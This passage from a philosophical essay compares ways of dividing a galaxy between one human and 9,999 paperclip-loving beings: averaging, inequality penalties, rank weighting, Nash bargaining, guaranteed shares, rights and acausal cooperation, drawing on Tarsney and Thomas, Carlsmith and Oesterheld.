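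If Alice picks the person at 0, Ben can ignore that person and will choose the one at 6, which makes the average from Alice's position 3. If she picks the person at −1, Ben will choose the three at 5, because they bring his average to 3.5 rather than 2.5. Alice therefore creates the worse life to influence Ben. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 from Alice's position and 5 from Ben's.

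Averagers are also open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy wants the highest average and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants the highest total. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives, each worth almost zero, and send us proof. We would then make almost the same choices as people who want the highest total. This wouldn't work if the universe already contained a far larger population that the Andromedans couldn't affect.

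An average also depends on where one being stops and the next begins. Carlsmith points out that if we can redraw these boundaries as we like, we can describe the same world as one large, good life or as a vast number of small, worse ones. Redrawing them changes the average but not the total good in the world. Someone trying to maximize the average would therefore have to decide how many minds are in a cluster of linked digital minds before knowing what to do.

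### Giving weight to equality

Perhaps it is unfair for the human to get nothing while the paperclippers get everything they want. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a view that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. The penalty is the average gap between two beings picked at random, multiplied by the number of beings and by a constant. The constant has to be less than one half, or making someone better off could make the world worse.

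The inequality penalty barely helps the human. If all the resources go to paperclips, the human scores 0 and each paperclipper scores 1. Two beings picked at random have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the human and a paperclipper, so the average gap is about 0.0002. Multiplying that by the 10,000 beings gives about 2, and multiplying by the constant gives a penalty of less than 1. An even split of the resources would remove the penalty but reduce the total from 9,999 to 5,000. Giving the human a smaller share would also lower the total by far more than it lowers the penalty, so the highest score still comes from giving the human nothing.

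Another view ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives less weight to each successive being. In the version that Tarsney and Thomas take from Asheim and Zuber, the worst-off being has a weight of β, the next β², and the next β³, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, a human who has less than the paperclippers gets a weight of 0.4, while all 9,999 paperclippers together get about 0.27, so on this view we should move resources to the human until both sides have half. If β is more than one half, the paperclippers' combined weight is greater than the human's and the human gets nothing.

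This theory can protect one human against any number of paperclippers, but only by letting one being outweigh any number of slightly luckier ones. If β is 0.4, a small benefit to the worst-off person matters more than the same benefit to everyone else in the galaxy. The theory also implies that adding people with wonderful lives can make the world worse if enough beings already have slightly better lives, even when the average life is terrible. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy to them.

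Many other views that reject simple addition, including several egalitarian ones, behave like additive theories when the background population is large enough. The additive theory they resemble may give extra weight to beings who are badly off, but 9,999 others can still outweigh one human who gets that extra weight.

### Bargaining over the galaxy

The human could also do better under a rule that looks for a deal everyone could accept. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains, compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. It gave the human one part in 10,000 when all 10,000 beings bargained as individuals and nobody would get anything without a deal. If the human's share is h, the product in that case is

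h × (1 − h)⁹⁹⁹⁹.

If the paperclippers bargain as one group instead, the product is only

h × (1 − h),

which is highest when h is one half. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the human's share is 5,000 times larger.

Both versions have some appeal. Bargaining between individuals treats each paperclipper as the human's equal, while bargaining between groups gives paperclips and gardens equal claims, however many supporters each has. But under the group version, two paperclipper clans could raise their combined share from a half to two thirds by bargaining separately, and under the individual version, the paperclippers could reduce the human's share by copying themselves. We need to decide who counts as a party before we can calculate anyone's share.

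It also matters what happens if the talks fail. Suppose two groups bargain, and without a deal the human would keep a share a and the paperclippers would take a share b. The Nash solution then gives the human

(1 + a − b)/2.

If the paperclippers could seize nine tenths of the galaxy and the fighting would destroy the rest, a is 0 and b is 0.9, so the human gets 5 per cent. If they could seize everything without a fight, the human gets nothing. Bargaining mainly protects minorities that can hold out or cause trouble.

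A fairer negotiation could start everyone from zero, regardless of their actual power. This would protect a helpless human as well as the paperclippers stuck in DiGiovanni's box. But someone would still have to decide who takes part. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a powerful AI would do what all living humans would want after reflection. Yudkowsky's reasons for counting all living humans rather than just the programmers include fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks these reasons plausibly extend to any artificial minds that matter morally and already share the world with us. If we exclude them because their values differ from ours, we may have to exclude many humans too.

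A guaranteed share is simpler. We could set aside a fixed part of the resources for each being or group and use the rest to maximise total satisfaction. The table shows how much total satisfaction this would lose in the original case, where the human and the paperclippers all have equally strong, linear preferences.

| Rule | Human's share | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total or highest average | Nothing | 9,999 |
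| Total minus the penalty for inequality | Nothing | 9,999 |
| Nash bargain between 10,000 individuals | 1/10,000 | About 9,998 |
| Guaranteed 1/10,000 for each being | 1/10,000 | About 9,998 |
| Nash bargain between two groups | Half | 5,000 |
| Weights that shrink with rank, with β at 0.4 | Half | 5,000 |

Guaranteeing the human a ten-thousandth of the galaxy reduces total preference satisfaction by only about a ten-thousandth, whereas guaranteeing half reduces it by about half. A total preference utilitarian must reject even the smaller guarantee, but it is hard to believe that the difference between a total of 9,999 and a total of 9,998 matters more than whether the human gets anything.

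Guaranteeing everyone a share doesn't limit what they may do with it, so a sadist could use theirs to build a torture chamber. Each share could also shrink to almost nothing if every new being got an equal one and paperclippers kept copying themselves.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

Rights limit what a majority may do to others, even if violating them would increase total preference satisfaction. Carlsmith approaches rights by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in neat boxes in their backyards. Most people in a liberal society would think this was the sect's own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

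He contrasts this attitude with meddling preferences, his term for preferences about what other people do with things that are properly theirs. A neighbour who wants to turn the sect's backyards into flower beds has a meddling preference, and so does a distant paperclipper who wants the human's garden to become a heap of clips. Total preference utilitarianism counts both preferences in full, but an ethics of boundaries lets people keep their clips and gardens even if nearly everybody else would prefer otherwise.

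The same rule also restrains us. Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclippers and could take it over. Nobody there is suffering or especially happy. He thinks the newcomer should mostly leave them alone, even if the newcomer cares far more about fun than about paperclips. He wouldn't extend this tolerance to a torture chamber in a private living room. When we have good reason to cross one boundary, it is often to stop someone from violating another.

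This handles the sadists better than adding up preferences did, because the victim has a right not to be tortured no matter how many beings want it. It also means that the paperclippers have no right to take steel that a human owns. But it doesn't determine who should get resources that nobody owns yet.

As Carlsmith continues the story, the sect works hard, grows quickly and gradually comes to own most of the world, without cheating or threatening anyone. It then turns nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips. No one has broken a law or violated a right, and everyone else still has a safe backyard, which is enormous by today's standards.

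Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of loss from the sect killing everyone and taking their property. Distant galaxies don't belong to us now, so he compares the situation to two countries racing to settle an empty territory. In his view, we may compete with the sect for the galaxies and defend ourselves if it attacks, but having better plans for the stars doesn't entitle us to attack a peaceful sect.

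That distinction seems right, but it shows that rights may not protect much. If the paperclippers already owned almost everything, respecting property would leave the human with almost nothing, and we would need a separate argument for sharing. Carlsmith admits that such questions are hard, including whether wild animals own their territory and whether a government may tax rich paperclippers to help poor beings who want to make staples. He also notes that agents could respect every boundary in a future with no love, joy or even consciousness. To avoid that, beings who care about these things need enough power to sustain them.

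It is also unclear who has rights. Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance to sophisticated agents that may not be conscious. He imagines aliens who decide that humans don't matter because our brains lack a feature they call being "schmonscious". We would want them to be more cautious, so perhaps we should be too. Rights would then protect some unfeeling paperclippers, though perhaps not a simple automatic factory. This is less alarming than summing all their preferences, because paperclippers with only a right to be left alone don't gain a claim to the whole galaxy by multiplying.

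### Planting apple trees

Carlsmith's answer combines respect for others with limited partiality towards some values. He would rather impose his will on others to some extent than serve every paperclipper and sadist.

He compares someone who helps others in this way to Johnny Appleseed, who became famous in America for planting apple trees in many places. Johnny plants apple trees because they are what he has to offer, not because apples are objectively better than cherries. Similarly, we have an idea of a good life that includes things like joy, friendship and understanding, and we hope others can have such lives. Most humans share much of this idea, but paperclippers may not, however long they reflect.

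The comparison doesn't justify forcing apples on anyone. If some beings don't want what we offer, Carlsmith would focus more on helping others who do. He also largely favors helping beings on their own terms, especially those we already share the world with. In one of his examples, a boy called Billy wants an Xbox, but his grandmother would rather give him a guide to wildflowers. Carlsmith thinks we should lean heavily towards giving him the Xbox.

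He would also cooperate with beings whose aims he doesn't share. Humans and paperclippers can both gain from peace, trade and institutions that they all accept. But he doesn't think morality is only cooperation, because that would wrongly leave out beings who are too weak to offer anything in return, and he wants to help them too.

In the test case, Carlsmith would therefore make some clips for paperclippers he sympathised with, keep his agreements with them and leave their property alone. He would put most of his effort into the lives and experiences he values. He gives no formula for how many clips to make, so two people who followed his advice could reach quite different answers.

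One objection is that this is no longer impartial. A helper who gives 9,999 paperclippers a few clips and then spends the rest of the galaxy on human flourishing seems to be pursuing a personal interest. Carlsmith raises this worry himself and asks whether saving lives would then be so different from collecting stamps.

He replies in part that it depends on what impartiality means. Someone who would be equally happy to give joy or knowledge to anyone who wants it, human or alien, is impartial about who receives them. This is a fair point, and it distinguishes his view from favouring humans. But it doesn't make him impartial between different aims, because a paperclipper that has no use for joy or knowledge gains nothing from his willingness to hand them out equally.

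Carlsmith largely concedes this. Asked whether such picky help is what passes for impartial altruism, he says it basically is, and that he knows of nothing better. He compares moral realism to belief in one god. In his own view there are many, including gods of joy, paperclips and torture, and gods of peace who want the others to get along. The preference utilitarian tries to combine them all into a single god, but he thinks the result is grotesque and that we have to choose which gods to serve.

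He still sees ordinary differences between saving lives and collecting stamps. Most people want others to cure diseases and prevent suffering, while very few care whether anyone completes a stamp collection. Caring about another person's life also means caring about something beyond our own minds. Neither difference proves that these aims are correct, since a paperclipper also cares about the world beyond its own mind, but both are good reasons not to call saving lives a mere hobby.

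An uncomfortable consequence of this position is that a paperclipper could follow the same advice. It would give humans a few gardens, respect their boundaries and fill the rest of the galaxy with clips, which are what it has to offer. Carlsmith couldn't tell this paperclipper that it was mistaken about value. He could only hope that it was as considerate as he was, or that humans had enough power to bargain well.

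### Can we bargain with beings we will never meet?

Carlsmith sets cooperation aside when he asks whether to build factories for distant paperclippers who will never interact with Earth. Ordinary trade is impossible, since they can't reward or punish him. Oesterheld has argued that we may have reason to cooperate with such beings anyway.

For example, suppose two people who think in exactly the same way each decide whether to give up $1 so that the other gets $10. They can't communicate, and neither choice affects the other. But if one decides to give, that is strong evidence that the other has too. Someone who goes by this evidence should give, because people like them who give tend to end up with $9 more, while those who don't tend to gain nothing.

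A large enough universe probably contains many beings who reason as we do but want different things. Suppose we could make clips from the iron on a dead moon, at a cost of 1 unit by our standards. Some distant paperclippers could likewise leave a few warm planets alone so that life could flourish there, which would be worth 10 units to us. If our decision to make the clips raises the probability that they spare the planets by p, the expected gain by our standards is

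10p − 1.

Making the clips is therefore worthwhile if p is more than 10 per cent. We would make them for the sake of the life on those planets, without needing to think that a paperclip had any value.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning, because our choice doesn't cause the paperclippers to do anything. On causal decision theory, only the effects of our actions matter, so making the clips loses us 1 unit and gains us nothing. Tarsney and Thomas assume this theory when they treat distant populations as part of the background, and they leave other decision theories for future research. We also can't observe these civilisations, so our estimates of what they want and how closely their decisions resemble ours would be very uncertain.

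Even if the reasoning works, it supports a different policy from maximising total preference satisfaction. It provides no reason to help an unthinking clip factory whose behaviour has no connection with our decisions, however many copies of it exist. It also implies that we should stop making clips once another one would set back our goals more than we could expect distant paperclippers to advance them in return. Sophisticated sadists could qualify as partners too, so someone who relied on this argument alone might have to consider their wishes, and would need another reason to refuse them.
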